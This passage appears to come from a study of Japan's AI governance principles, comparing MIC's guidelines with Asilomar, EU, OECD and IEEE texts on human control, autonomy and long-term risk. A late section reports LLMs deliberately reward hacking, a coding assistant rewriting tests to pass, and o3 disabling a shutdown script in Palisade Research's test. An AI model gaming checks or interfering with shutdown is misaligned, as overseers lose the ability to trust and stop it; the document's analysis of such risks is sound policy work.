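In the 2017 draft, "users" included everyone from a cloud company to a child with a talking toy. The conference now divided users by role. Most of the examples below come from the 2018 draft.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI service provider | A business that supplies AI services, updates or further training to others | A company that runs self-driving taxis |
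| Business user | Someone who uses AI at work without supplying it to others, including public bodies | A doctor who uses a medical AI service |
| Consumer user | Anyone else who uses AI | The owner of a smart speaker |
| Data provider | Someone who supplies data from which another party's AI learns | A hospital that shares its scans |
| Third party | Someone whose rights or interests are affected by another person's AI | A pedestrian, or a friend who visits the smart speaker's owner |

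One company can belong to several classes. A carmaker that sends updates to the taxis it has sold is both a developer and a service provider.

The 2018 draft also had a class of "indirect users", such as a patient whose doctor consults an AI system or a loan applicant whose bank uses one. The conference dropped this class in 2019 and broadened its definition of third parties to cover these people. The new classification is simpler, but it puts patients in the same class as pedestrians, who usually have no equivalent of a doctor to question.

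### The ten principles and the phases of use

The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) orders the principles by their main purpose, with those that promote the benefits of AI first, then those that reduce its risks, and last those that foster trust.

| Principle | Whom it addresses | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proper utilization | All users | Use AI within a suitable scope, and divide roles sensibly between people and AI and among users |
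| 2. Data quality | Users and data providers | Pay attention to the quality of the data from which AI learns |
| 3. Collaboration | Mainly businesses and data providers | Help AI systems work together, and remember that connecting them can cause or amplify risks |
| 4. Safety | All users | Take care that AI does not harm people or property through motors and other moving parts |
| 5. Security | Users and data providers | Pay attention to the security of AI |
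| 6. Privacy | Users and data providers | Take care not to infringe other people's privacy or their own |
| 7. Dignity and autonomy | All users | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy |
| 8. Fairness | Businesses and data providers | Watch for bias, and take care that AI does not discriminate unfairly against individuals or groups |
| 9. Transparency | Businesses | Pay attention to whether people can check what goes into and comes out of a system, and explain its judgments |
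| 10. Accountability | All users | Make efforts to answer to the people affected |

Some of the advice under these headings is specific. For data quality, the conference wanted businesses to set a minimum level of accuracy in advance and retrain any system that fell below it. For privacy, it warned consumers not to become so attached to a pet robot that they told it their own or other people's secrets. Its definition of accountability includes naming a responsible person, giving reasons and paying compensation where necessary.

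The conference split the principles into 27 points and made a table of when to consider each one. These are some of the entries for businesses that operate their own AI:

| Point | Building the AI | Installing it in a system | Making it available | Operating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of training data | Yes | | | |
| Ability to explain judgments | Yes | | | |
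| Risks from connecting AI systems | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to life, body or property | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping logs | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of decisions and emotions | | | Yes | Yes |

A project manager can use the table as a checklist. It correctly places explanation early, because a company may find an opaque system difficult to explain once it is built. The conference also described a planning phase, in which a business decides what it wants AI to do, but the table has no column for that phase. It therefore omits the decision whether to use AI for a given purpose at all.

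### When a person should decide

Under the principle of proper utilization, the conference wanted people to decide whether and how to use an AI's judgment, where this was "necessary and possible". The 2018 draft suggested four criteria:

1. The rights and interests that the judgment affects, and what the people affected want.
2. The reliability of the AI's judgment compared with a person's.
3. The time available for a person to decide.
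4. The ability that the user is likely to have.

Suppose an AI system marks a possible tumour on a lung scan. The patient's life may depend on the diagnosis, and many patients want a doctor to make it. There is usually time for a radiologist to check the scan, and radiologists have the necessary training. Three of the criteria therefore favour human judgment. The second may not favour it if the system misses fewer tumours than the radiologist does. The conference did not rank the criteria, so a hospital would have to decide how much the system's better record should count.

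The radiologist's review could also become a formality. In its 2019 annex, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications acknowledges that a person with the final say may in practice stop disagreeing with the AI. It recommends deciding in advance which questions the person must judge, with the help of the AI's explanations. It also suggests checking the result with a second AI, or changing the input slightly to see how the output changes. The radiologist might have to consider whether an old scar explains the mark, and then run the program again on a slightly rotated image. If the program no longer detects a tumour, the first result was probably unreliable.

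In a self-driving car, time matters most. If the car's sensors fail just in front of a lorry, the driver has only a second or two to react and may be out of practice. Leaving the decision to the driver is therefore a bad idea, even though the high stakes seem to call for a human decision.

In a planned handover, by contrast, the car might warn the driver well before the end of the motorway on which it can drive itself. In 2018 the conference had only asked what people should pay attention to in such cases. In 2019 it answered that someone must settle who is responsible before, during and after the handover, and that the service provider should explain when and how it happens and give any necessary training. This is good advice, but the conference did not suggest a minimum warning time. Without one, the driver may be responsible for a car that nobody could have controlled.

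Training also does not help a taxi passenger who cannot drive. The annex includes a better arrangement for this case, a car with a kill switch separate from the AI. A passenger who sees danger only has to press the switch, and another part of the system overrides the AI and brings the car safely to a halt. A similar diagram, from an adviser to the engineering company Nabtesco, shows a care robot with a touch sensor that can trigger an emergency stop independently of the AI.

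The conference listed using the kill switch and disconnecting the system from the network among the first steps to take after an accident, qualifying both with "where possible". Some qualification is sensible, since suddenly stopping a machine can also be dangerous. The conference asked businesses to plan these steps in advance but, as in 2017, did not ask them to hold back a system they could not stop.

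The 2019 text adds a fifth criterion, how much protection the matter needs. The annex illustrates it only by contrasting a person handling an individual application with an AI handling applications in bulk. This probably means that sensitive cases should go to a person and routine ones to a machine, but someone first has to identify the sensitive cases.

### Risks from connected AI systems

Under collaboration, the conference warned that an AI might become uncontrollable once it connects to others. Loss of control is the example in the main text, and the annex then lists seven more specific risks:

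- One operator's problem spreads to the whole system.
- AI systems fail to coordinate with each other.
- Their interactions become too complex for anyone to check a decision.
- A few AI systems gain too much influence, to the disadvantage of companies or individuals.
- Many AI systems make the same judgment or act in the same way, so that competition and control in a market break down.
- Information from different fields collects in one central AI and infringes people's privacy.
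- An AI behaves unexpectedly.

The conference illustrated the last of these with a home in which one appliance receives an update. If the other appliances and the robot butler that manages them have not adapted to the update, their judgments may conflict, even if every machine passes its maker's tests.

Six of the seven risks were already in the 2018 draft. The new one concerns many systems acting alike. It resembles the mutual reinforcement between AI systems that the Cabinet Office's council had left out of the Social Principles, so MIC's text is more complete on this point.

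In 2018 the conference had mainly asked users to pay attention to these risks, but in 2019 it asked businesses to analyse them, share the analysis with whoever runs the connected systems, plan a response and inform consumers. Two hospitals that link their diagnostic systems could take these steps before anything went wrong, but a trading firm could not, because its program deals with thousands of others whose owners it does not know.

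The conference also replaced many of the draft's other open questions with suggestions. It added that public bodies should be able to explain the policy choices behind an algorithm and how they will audit it. It suggested that they limit by contract what a supplier can keep secret, and that they involve minorities in the design. These measures are more useful than a general call for transparency because an official can write them into a tender.

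### A program that predicts crime

The annex applies the principles to two model cases. One is a self-driving car. The other is a system that takes video of people and judges whether they might commit a crime. The advice follows the stages of the work:

1. When collecting data, do not film only people from particular areas. Respect the privacy of those on film and record how the data was gathered.
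2. When labelling the data, do not mark someone as a likely criminal because they look frightening.
3. When training the program, design the calculations so that they do not discriminate by race, for example.
4. When using the program, involve a person in the decision and consider the rights of the end users whom it affects.

Each step would remove a source of error. But even careful developers would lack a good label for the second step, because an image does not show what someone is going to do. If they used arrest records instead, the program would learn whom the police tend to arrest.

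Accuracy is a problem even with perfect labels. Suppose 100,000 people pass the camera and ten of them are about to commit a crime. A program that correctly classifies 99 percent of both offenders and innocent people would catch about ten offenders and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be right.

The program also does poorly by the conference's own criteria. On fairness, the conference called for human judgment where statistical prediction is difficult, where people need a convincing reason for a decision, or where the data may contain bias against minorities. All three conditions apply to the program, but a guard who reviews an alarm sees the same video as the program and has little other information, so human judgment would add little protection.

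The model case also misidentifies the people most at risk. Under the conference's definitions, the end user is the shop or police force that operates the system, and the people on film are third parties. More seriously, the advice starts with collecting data and skips the question of whether the system is worth building. The conference might have noticed this omission if it had included a column for planning.

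### What one principle costs another

The annex includes a diagram of conflicts between the principles, which the conference wanted companies to bear in mind when choosing their measures.

| Doing more of this | Can mean | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting privacy | Less accuracy | The AI has less distinctive data to learn from |
| Keeping logs | Higher costs, and less security and privacy | Someone has to store and protect the records |
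| Explaining judgments | Less accuracy, higher costs, and less security and privacy | Models that people can interpret may perform worse, and explanations can reveal information |
| Removing bias from an algorithm | Less accuracy | The correction distorts the data |
| Collecting representative data | Less security and privacy | The AI needs more people's data |

A taxi company that stored every second of video for a year could investigate accidents thoroughly, but it would pay a lot for storage and hold a record of every passenger's journeys. The conference listed factors to weigh, including how often to record, how precisely and for how long, and noted that dangerous uses may need fuller logs, but it did not recommend how to balance them. The company could reduce the storage cost and the privacy risk by deleting the video after a few days unless there had been an accident.

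Part of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy against prejudiced decisions. If managers have favoured men for years, a program that treats women fairly will match the managers' past decisions less closely and so appear less accurate.

The annex also offers several measures of fairness, which the Social Principles had lacked. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company whose managers would hire 30 of the men and 10 of the women. The company could try three of these measures:

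- It could remove gender from the data ("unawareness"). The program might still penalise career breaks, which more women take. The annex warns of this kind of indirect bias.
- It could require the program to select the same share of men and women ("demographic parity"), such as 20 of each.
- It could require the program's errors to be equally common for both groups ("equalized odds"). If the managers' decisions count as correct, a program that copied them exactly would make no errors, so it would pass while still choosing 30 men and 10 women.

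The company has to choose a measure, and its choice may decide who gets a job. The conference advised companies to consider the social context, but did not suggest consulting the applicants about the choice.

### Duties that people may be unable to meet

The conference hoped consumers would learn enough to make a sound final judgment when that was their role, check regularly that they were using AI properly, install updates, and report any doubts about security. An 85-year-old with a care robot may be unable to do most of this. A clinic with two doctors would also struggle to monitor whether its diagnostic program was becoming less accurate.

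One of the guidelines' basic philosophies is to divide roles according to the ability and knowledge each party is likely to have. The conference "expected" businesses to take measures but called them only "desirable" for consumers. A business user who does not operate the AI can ask the developer or service provider to act, but a consumer who does operate it may need to take as much care as a developer. This is fair because someone who retrains a program at home has more influence over it than someone who only switches it on.

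The answer is mostly adequate for consumers, since nobody could reasonably blame the 85-year-old for missing a step that is only desirable. The 2024 guidelines for businesses went further and left out people who use AI outside their work. Those guidelines merged this text with two others, according to 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). The clinic is in a harder position because it has to notice a problem before it can ask for help, and the supplier's duty to respond is voluntary, like the clinic's own.

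People also need to know that AI is involved. The final classes of users don't distinguish people who know they are using AI from those who don't, or take account of children, older people and people with disabilities, as some members had wanted in 2018. The conference did ask businesses to publish a policy when an AI's judgments directly affect consumers or third parties, and to notify people actively when the effects could be serious. But it considered publication optional where a person effectively makes the final decision. So Noriko Arai's problem of undisclosed AI in medical diagnosis remains, even where the doctor almost always agrees with the program.

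The 2018 draft had a better rule for dividing the work. It took into account each user's ability and knowledge and how easily they could carry out a measure, and it expected them to bear matching responsibility. Under this rule, the supplier of the diagnostic program should monitor the program's accuracy, because it can do so for every clinic at once. In 2019, the conference made the division of roles a basic philosophy but left out both ease and responsibility. It listed how to share responsibility when something goes wrong as a future task.

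## Control, autonomy and long-term risk in Japanese and Western principles

Four sets of AI principles appeared within nine weeks in spring 2019. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 25 March, and the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles four days later. An expert group set up by the European Commission released its guidelines on 8 April. The OECD's 36 members and six partner countries adopted a recommendation on 22 May. In its overview of the year, the Conference toward AI Network Society concluded that countries were reaching a consensus on principles and would now discuss how to carry them out.

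AI researchers and others agreed on the 23 Asilomar principles in January 2017, two years before Japan's Social Principles, at a Future of Life Institute conference in California. Five of the Asilomar principles concern longer-term issues, including superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

The Asilomar list was an exception among Western principles in covering the loss of control over superintelligent machines. The OECD's recommendation contains nothing on the subject, and the EU group cut most of what it had drafted about it. The Asilomar list therefore doesn't show that Western experts in general worried about this risk and Japanese experts did not.

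### How MIC built its comparison table

MIC compared nine texts in a table attached to the draft of its 2019 report. The columns are MIC's own two sets of guidelines, the Social Principles, the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the four Western texts above, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profit organisations. The rows are 16 values, such as privacy and safety. Officials filled the cells by copying any provisions they thought matched each value, without scoring or commenting on them.

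The rows in MIC's table come from Japanese texts. Ten match the ten principles of the Utilization Guidelines. The other six are a human-centred society, diversity, sustainability, international cooperation, education, and human intervention or controllability, all of which the Japanese councils had written about. The Utilization Guidelines are the only text with an entry in every row.

This makes the table more useful for finding what foreign texts lack compared with Japan's than for finding what Japan's lack. A foreign idea without a Japanese equivalent has no row, so officials had to put it in the closest row or leave it out.

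They placed 19 of the 23 Asilomar principles and omitted four. Two of the omitted principles are about the goals and funding of research. A third, "capability caution", warns against assuming that future AI will stop at some upper limit. The fourth calls for planning against the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", as worded in the state resolution reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023).

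The other three long-term principles are in the table, next to provisions about quite different things:

| Asilomar principle | MIC's row | Government provisions in the same row |
|---|---|---|
| 20. Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care | Sustainable society | Use AI to solve social problems, reduce inequality and deal with climate change |
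| 22. AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly needs strict safety and control measures | Safety | Prevent injury by motors and other moving parts; remember that AI may mishandle rare events and attacks |
| 23. People should develop superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and the benefit of all humanity | Diversity and inclusion | Make systems easy to use, and do not leave anyone behind |

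None of the Japanese provisions mentions self-improving AI or superintelligence. The closest is the AI society's request that its members try to eliminate threats to the safety of humanity.

MIC did not explain the omissions. Capability caution and the two research principles are not really values, so officials may have found no row for them. That explanation is less convincing for catastrophic risk, which would have fitted under safety as easily as self-improvement did. But the table also shows signs of haste. One OECD quotation still has a phrase in square brackets, which suggests that officials copied it from a negotiating draft. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that anyone at MIC wanted to hide the subject.

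### What people should control, and how

MIC combined human intervention and controllability in a single row, but they are different. A company may freely decide to use an AI system and then be unable to stop it. The texts differ in which of these problems they address.

| Text | What people should control | Who controls it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Draft Guidelines | AI systems that can connect to a network | People or other trusted AI | Supervise, stop, disconnect or repair the system, as far as the technology allows |
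| Social Principles | How they use AI | Whoever uses it | Not specified |
| Utilization Guidelines | Whether and how to act on an AI's judgment | Users, where necessary and possible | Human review and planned handovers |
| Asilomar | Which decisions to delegate, and for what purpose | Humans | Align the AI's goals with human values; strictly control self-improving AI |
| IEEE's general principles | Safe and effective operation | Operators | Have the knowledge and skill that the system's makers specify |
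| EU guidelines | Single decisions, the running of the system and its overall use | Humans | Three forms of oversight, and a fallback plan |
| OECD recommendation | AI systems in general | Organisations and people that develop or run AI | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" |

The 2017 draft is the most specific of these texts about what to do with a machine that is going wrong, although its guidance is only that developers should pay attention to the matter. In 2024 the OECD added a similar provision to its recommendation, that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways.

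The draft's main fault is that it treats all AI alike. Preferred Networks pointed out in its May 2018 statement to the Cabinet Office's council that ordinary software often changes its output according to past data. A Japanese keyboard program, for example, reorders its suggestions according to what the user has typed. Under MIC's definition this program is AI, so its developers should consider whether people can supervise and stop it effectively, though few of them would find this advice useful.

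The EU group dealt with this problem by distinguishing three forms of oversight, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Suppose an electricity company uses AI to balance supply and demand every second:

- With a human in the loop, an engineer could step in at every decision. This is impossible at that speed.
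- With a human on the loop, the engineer watches the system run and intervenes when something looks wrong.
- With a human in command, managers oversee the system's wider effects and decide when to use it, and whether to use it at all.

The company would also need a fallback plan, such as returning to an older program with fixed rules. It would probably have one human on the loop and another in command, and could explain to a regulator why nobody approved each adjustment.

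In the controllability row, MIC also quoted the Social Principles' clause on human decisions. This makes the Principles look more demanding than they are, since a company would satisfy the clause simply by choosing to install an AI system.

The Asilomar participants wanted to solve the problem at the design stage, by making highly autonomous systems whose goals people could be sure would match human values "throughout their operation". If this worked, operators would rarely need to stop them. MIC put the principle under human dignity. The 2017 draft's footnote on reward hacking is about the same problem, since a system that games its goal has a goal that does not match what its developer wanted. But the Japanese experts treated reward hacking as a risk to test for, and did not make alignment a principle.

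The OECD asks only that safeguards be appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. This standard is about as easy to meet as the Japanese one, so Japan was not alone in its reluctance to promise control.

### The autonomy of people and of machines

Like English, Japanese uses one word, *jiritsu*, for the autonomy of both people and machines. In the 2017 draft, MIC's experts used it both for the "individual autonomy" that AI should respect and, in a footnote on general AI, for AI with autonomy of its own. A text that mentions autonomy often may therefore contain very little about machines that act by themselves.

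A machine's autonomy and its effect on human autonomy can vary independently. A shopping app that only makes recommendations has little autonomy, but it can weaken its user's autonomy by exploiting moments of tiredness or loneliness. A driverless tractor in an empty field has a great deal of autonomy but does not threaten human autonomy.

The Japanese government's texts focus mostly on protecting people. In the Social Principles, the Cabinet Office's council warned against depending too much on AI and against using it to manipulate other people's decisions. MIC's Utilization Guidelines also warn against using AI to manipulate emotions.

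The *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018 by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), went further in protecting individuals. The group wanted consumers to have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, to decide whether to be subject to its decisions, to opt out and to withdraw.

It also made "governance of AI autonomy" a separate requirement from respect for human autonomy. A footnote describes five levels of machine autonomy, from a program that gives fixed responses to a machine that has to understand the rules and conventions around it. The main text calls for more testing and stricter governance the more autonomy a system has, other things being equal. In the final version, the group merged the two requirements under the heading "human agency and oversight".

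None of the three Japanese texts has such a rule. The Utilization Guidelines' criteria for human review include the rights at stake and the time available, but not how freely the system can act. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to reduce their household bills, and it cancels their home insurance. They chose to use the agent and nobody manipulated them, so their autonomy in the Japanese sense is largely intact. The fault was giving the agent so much freedom without enough checks, which the EU group's rule directly addresses.

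The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) addressed machine autonomy in the last article of its 2017 guidelines, which states that an AI must be able to follow the same ethical guidelines as JSAI members before it can become a member or quasi-member of society. The EU group was much warier of "artificial moral agents", which would form their own moral judgments and act on them. It thought such agents could threaten human self-determination and make it harder to keep humans responsible.

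The society's article sets only a minimum condition for membership of society, since an AI might follow every guideline and still be a poor candidate. It also does not specify who would decide whether an AI had complied. But it is the only provision in MIC's table that sets ethical duties for an AI itself.

### Which texts mention superintelligence or catastrophe

| Text | General AI or superintelligence | Self-improving AI | Catastrophe |
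|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Draft Guidelines | General AI, in a footnote to the definition | Only unintended changes through learning | Loss of control, without discussion of how bad it could be |
| Social Principles | No | No | Only from causes other than AI |
| Utilization Guidelines | Not in the ten principles | No | Loss of control when AI systems connect |
| Asilomar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IEEE's general principles | No | No | No |
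| EU draft, 2018 | General AI | Yes | Possible harm "very high" |
| EU final text, 2019 | Both, in a footnote | No | High impact, without details |
| OECD recommendation | No | No | Only "unreasonable safety risk" |

The Social Principles begin with challenges that "endanger the survival of humankind", giving environmental problems, inequality and the depletion of resources as examples. They describe AI as "a key technology to rescue society" from these challenges. The council did not consider whether AI might itself endanger human survival.

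By contrast, the Asilomar participants wanted people to prepare for a risk in proportion to its expected impact, which is roughly its probability multiplied by the harm. If there is a one in a thousand chance that an AI accident will kill a billion people, the expected toll is a million deaths, almost as many as die on the world's roads in a year. On this reasoning, officials should not ignore a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely. But nobody had a reliable way to estimate the probability, and someone who put it at one in a billion would expect a single death and could reasonably work on something else.

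### How drafts lost their long-term sections

The EU group used similar reasoning in its draft. Its examples of long-term concerns were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group thought these might be very unlikely but very harmful, and wanted research to reduce the uncertainty.

A footnote explains the danger of self-improvement, in which each AI develops a more powerful successor. Even if the designers carefully gave the first system human values, nothing guarantees that each new generation will keep them. Another footnote warns that conscious machines might suffer, possibly in large numbers.

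The members could not agree on how worrying these issues were. They called the passage "highly controversial" and asked the public for views. According to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), the consultation drew more than 500 comments before it closed on 1 February 2019.

In the final version, the group moved the critical concerns from the first chapter to a separate part just before the conclusion. It reduced the long-term examples to one footnote, where it added that many people consider them unrealistic, and dropped the explanation of how self-improvement could go wrong. The main text still calls for regular assessment of long-term concerns. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote that April that industry representatives had wanted to remove all mention of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. His own list had included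 AI that people can no longer understand or control.

The IEEE similarly cut a chapter on the safety of general AI and superintelligence, which was in its 2016 and 2017 drafts but not in the first edition of 2019.

Much the same had happened in Tokyo in 2017. An earlier version of MIC's draft guidelines contains a long footnote with seven reasons for including general AI, and the minority's objection to them. The version of 28 July keeps general AI within the definition but gives technological neutrality as the only specific reason. The conference did not retreat on every point, since it added "loss of control" to the risks named in the statement of purpose.

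### Researchers of general AI in Japan

Some members of the Japanese councils took general AI seriously. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who was trying to build it, helped write the 2017 draft. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which Yamakawa had co-founded, prepared slides for the forum that MIC (総務省) held on 13 and 14 March 2017. The slides compared MIC's principles with the Asilomar principles, which were then about six weeks old. MIC's experts therefore had this comparison more than four months before they published their draft, and two years before officials made the table.

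Two of the initiative's founders, Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo, were among the 25 members of the council that wrote the Social Principles. Another member was Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist and the head of the company Araya, who had argued in 2017 that people should build conscious robots, but the Social Principles do not mention the subject. The EU group noted in its draft that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to create artificial consciousness, and it found the prospect ethically troubling.

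These researchers took part, but that did not mean anyone would press for a principle on long-term risk. Matsuo doubted that AI could create better AI without people. Yamakawa thought about humanity's survival, and in 2019 he published a paper on how a society of advanced AI systems might help keep peace among humans. But someone who hopes to build general AI and thinks it might protect humanity has less reason to ask for restrictions than someone who mainly fears it.

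### Why the principles are so quiet about it

One possible explanation is industrial policy. In its later guidelines for businesses, MIC (総務省) gives three reasons for preferring voluntary guidance: AI could help with labour shortages, laws change too slowly to keep up with the technology, and detailed rules might hold back innovation. A government with these priorities would not want to frighten the public. This explains the absence of binding rules better than the silence on superintelligence, because a voluntary sentence on the subject would have placed almost no burden on companies. The Asilomar principles also had support from people who were building advanced AI.

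The ELSI method may also have led experts away from long-term risk. They start from existing or expected products and ask what ethical, legal and social problems each could cause, so they are unlikely to consider a technology that has no products yet. This explanation fits the Cabinet Office's advisory board, which limited itself to the near future, but not MIC, whose experts had cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2016. An ethical approach also does not have to exclude long-term risk, since the EU group started from fundamental rights and still wrote about self-improving AI.

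Many participants did not believe in general AI. Preferred Networks called it a hypothesis with no visible technical path. The company accepted that there is some value in discussing stories like the one an MIC team wrote about a family with a humanlike household robot in the 2030s. But it warned that fiction is easy to talk about and can distract people from realistic risks. It wanted experts to discuss specific scenarios.

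Koichi Hori, who was on the government committee discussing guidelines for AI development in 2016 and later joined the Social Principles council, was less dismissive. *What Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be?* (Hori, 2016) argued that neither "don't worry" nor "stop the research" was an adequate answer to people's fears about AI. Hori thought AI should amplify human thinking and not replace people. He wanted detailed guidelines for different uses and technologies, and wanted manufacturers to profit from following them too.

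The need for consensus is probably the main reason for the silence on long-term risk, because some members' disbelief was enough to keep the subject out. Members who disagree about what fairness requires can still publish a sentence about it, since they all want fairness. Agreeing on a sentence about superintelligence is harder when half the group thinks the subject is absurd. The computer scientists and lawyers who disagreed over whether people could control future AI had already settled on vague wording in 2017. The EU group openly recorded a similar disagreement and then cut the passage.

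This explanation also accounts for the Western texts. The OECD needed the agreement of dozens of governments and produced a text with no long-term section. The Asilomar participants adopted only principles that at least 90 percent of them supported, but the conference's organisers were already concerned about advanced AI. Who took part and what they had to agree on seem to have mattered more than which country they were in.

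### The principles and the AI of 2026

The 2017 draft has aged best on reward hacking. At the time, reward hacking usually happened by accident, when a program trying actions more or less at random found one that scored well without doing the job. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post, recent large language models often reason about how people are evaluating them and deliberately choose a trick that earns a high score, sometimes in several steps.

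This makes the draft's remedy less reliable. MIC's experts wanted developers to test a system in a sandbox and release it once they were satisfied, but a model that can detect what a test measures can pass it without being safe. Suppose a developer runs automated tests to check whether a programming assistant has fixed faults in some code. The assistant could rewrite the tests so that they always pass. The developer would have to read the code to notice, and may not have time when the assistant writes thousands of lines a day.

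The same problem affects the EU group's human-on-the-loop, who can intervene only if something looks wrong. MIC's idea that other trusted AI could help with supervision seems more practical now than it did in 2017. Developers already use AI to monitor AI, though the two systems may share the same faults.

The draft's exemption for closed laboratories is harder to defend now than when it was written. The conference assumed that the important risks begin when a system connects to a network. But a language model can learn to cheat during training, before anyone outside the laboratory has used it, and the behavior may be hard to remove by the time the model is connected.

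Stopping a system is also less simple than the texts imply. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down partway through. In some runs the model disabled the script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial, and the operators could still have cut the power, but it shows that developers need to check whether a model will interfere with a stop command, as well as whether the command exists. Of the texts in MIC's table, only Asilomar comes close to addressing this, in its principle on aligning an AI's goals and behaviour.

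AI now writes much of the code for new models, so self-improvement is no longer purely speculative either, though it is not yet the unsupervised process the EU group described in its draft. The group's question of whether each generation will keep the values of the one before is now a practical one for developers, but the final guidelines omit it.

Preferred Networks wanted to discuss general AI separately from systems built with machine learning, so that arguments about one would not confuse the other. This was sensible in 2018, when the two had little in common. The general-purpose models of 2026 came from machine learning, and they raise both kinds of question. The Asilomar principle of capability caution, which advised against assuming limits on future AI capabilities, turned out to be better guidance than most of the forecasts the councils heard. It was one of the four Asilomar principles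 that MIC left out of its table.

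## Does animism explain the Japanese approach?

According to a popular explanation, Japanese AI ethics is more about living with machines than controlling them because Japanese people see robots as partners. Scholars call this attitude techno-animism. The explanation draws on both religion and popular culture. Shinto, the country's native religion, and Japanese Buddhism both allow that objects may have spirits. Generations of children also grew up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy, the hero of a manga series that Osamu Tezuka began in 1952, and Doraemon, a robot cat.

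If the animism explanation is right, the Japanese texts may omit long-term risk less because of the need for consensus than because of a general ease with machines. The explanation requires that Japanese people feel differently about machines from people elsewhere, and that this feeling influenced the experts and officials who wrote the principles.

### Who holds the view

The anthropologist Tadao Umesao argued at a design congress in Kyoto in 1973 that, as cities replaced the countryside, the gods had begun to live in buildings, tools and machines. People hung New Year decorations on their cars and set out rice cakes for the telephone and the television. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), traces the term "techno-animism" to a 1983 essay by another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno. The American anthropologist Anne Allison made the term well known abroad in a 2006 book on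 Japanese toys and popular culture.

The idea is common among Japanese roboticists. One of them, Minoru Asada, wrote that people who feel that desks and cups have souls can easily accept a robot with a heart. The idea also has foreign supporters. The MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* endorses it and calls Shinto Japan's official national religion, although Japan has had no official religion since the Second World War.

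Naho Kitano, an anthropologist, extended the argument to ethics and claimed that animism had encouraged the Japanese to accept social robots and to write guidelines for them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of this argument, adds that ethical debate about robots in Japan is not very deep because people assume that designers will make robots respect society's values. This assumption would explain vague principles quite well if it were really that widespread.

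Osamu Sakura had told the policy institute NIRA in 2015 that a more intelligent machine need not be an enemy. For *Robot and ukiyo-e* (2021), he searched Google for words such as "robot", "human" and "relationships" in English and in Japanese, and took the first 100 relevant pictures from each search as evidence. A second pair of searches used different words. The table gives the number of pictures in which a person and a robot face each other or look in the same direction.

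| Search | Facing each other | Looking the same way |
|---|---|---|
| English, first set of words | 39 | 12 |
| Japanese, first set of words | 12 | 21 |
| English, second set of words | 24 | 7 |
| Japanese, second set of words | 11 | 16 |

Sakura interprets the difference using a theory from child psychology. At about nine months, babies begin to look at things together with their mothers, which requires them to understand that both are attending to the same object. The psychiatrist Osamu Kitayama had found this shared gaze in about 20 percent of 213 Japanese woodblock prints of mothers and children, compared with about 5 percent of Western paintings. Sakura concludes that Japanese photographers and illustrators unconsciously treat robots as fellows, and suggests this may partly explain why predictions of the singularity and of human extinction through AI have resonated less in Japan than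 in the West.

The counts are clear, but Sakura's interpretation of them is doubtful. The "same way" group includes pictures in which both figures look at the viewer, so a press photograph of an engineer posing beside a new robot would count as evidence of fellowship. Sakura also suggests that the face-to-face pictures show that Westerners may rank robots below people, like pets, and that this is a possible source of hostility. But most Western paintings of mothers and children also lack the shared gaze, so its absence is weak evidence of hostility.

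Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, places China, Japan and South Korea on a scale from seeing AI as a tool to seeing it as a partner. According to Heath's (2020) summary of the chapter, Gal puts Japan towards the partner end because of its academic thought, local practices and popular culture. Examples include religious rites for broken Aibo robot dogs and a home assistant in the form of a holographic wife. But Gal also finds that Japanese policy is moving towards the tool end, in line with international discussion, so this account only partly supports the claim that animism explains the Japanese approach.

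Comparison with South Korea and China further weakens the claim. South Korean television dramas feature robots as relatives and lovers, and a Chinese robot monk has more than a million followers on social media. Yet South Korea's guidelines put people firmly above machines, and China's were moving in the same direction. If similar stories and a shared Buddhist heritage can coexist with guidelines that treat machines as tools, they probably do not determine policy in Japan.

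Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki (2020), in *Harmonizing Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, argue that AI ethics needs perspectives from outside the West and should add harmony to its values. By harmony they mean well-balanced relationships and appropriate actions. They want AI systems to be tactful, which requires recognising what a situation calls for and roughly how the people in it feel. Shoko Suzuki had served on the Cabinet Office's advisory board of 2016–2017. The three would probably not have needed to propose adding harmony if the existing principles had already been built on it.

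### Coexistence and tools in the texts

MIC's guidelines provide the best textual support for the animism explanation. The 2016 concept of a Wisdom Network Society included coexistence with AI networks, and MIC's experts kept the phrase in the 2017 draft guidelines for developers and in the Utilization Guidelines.

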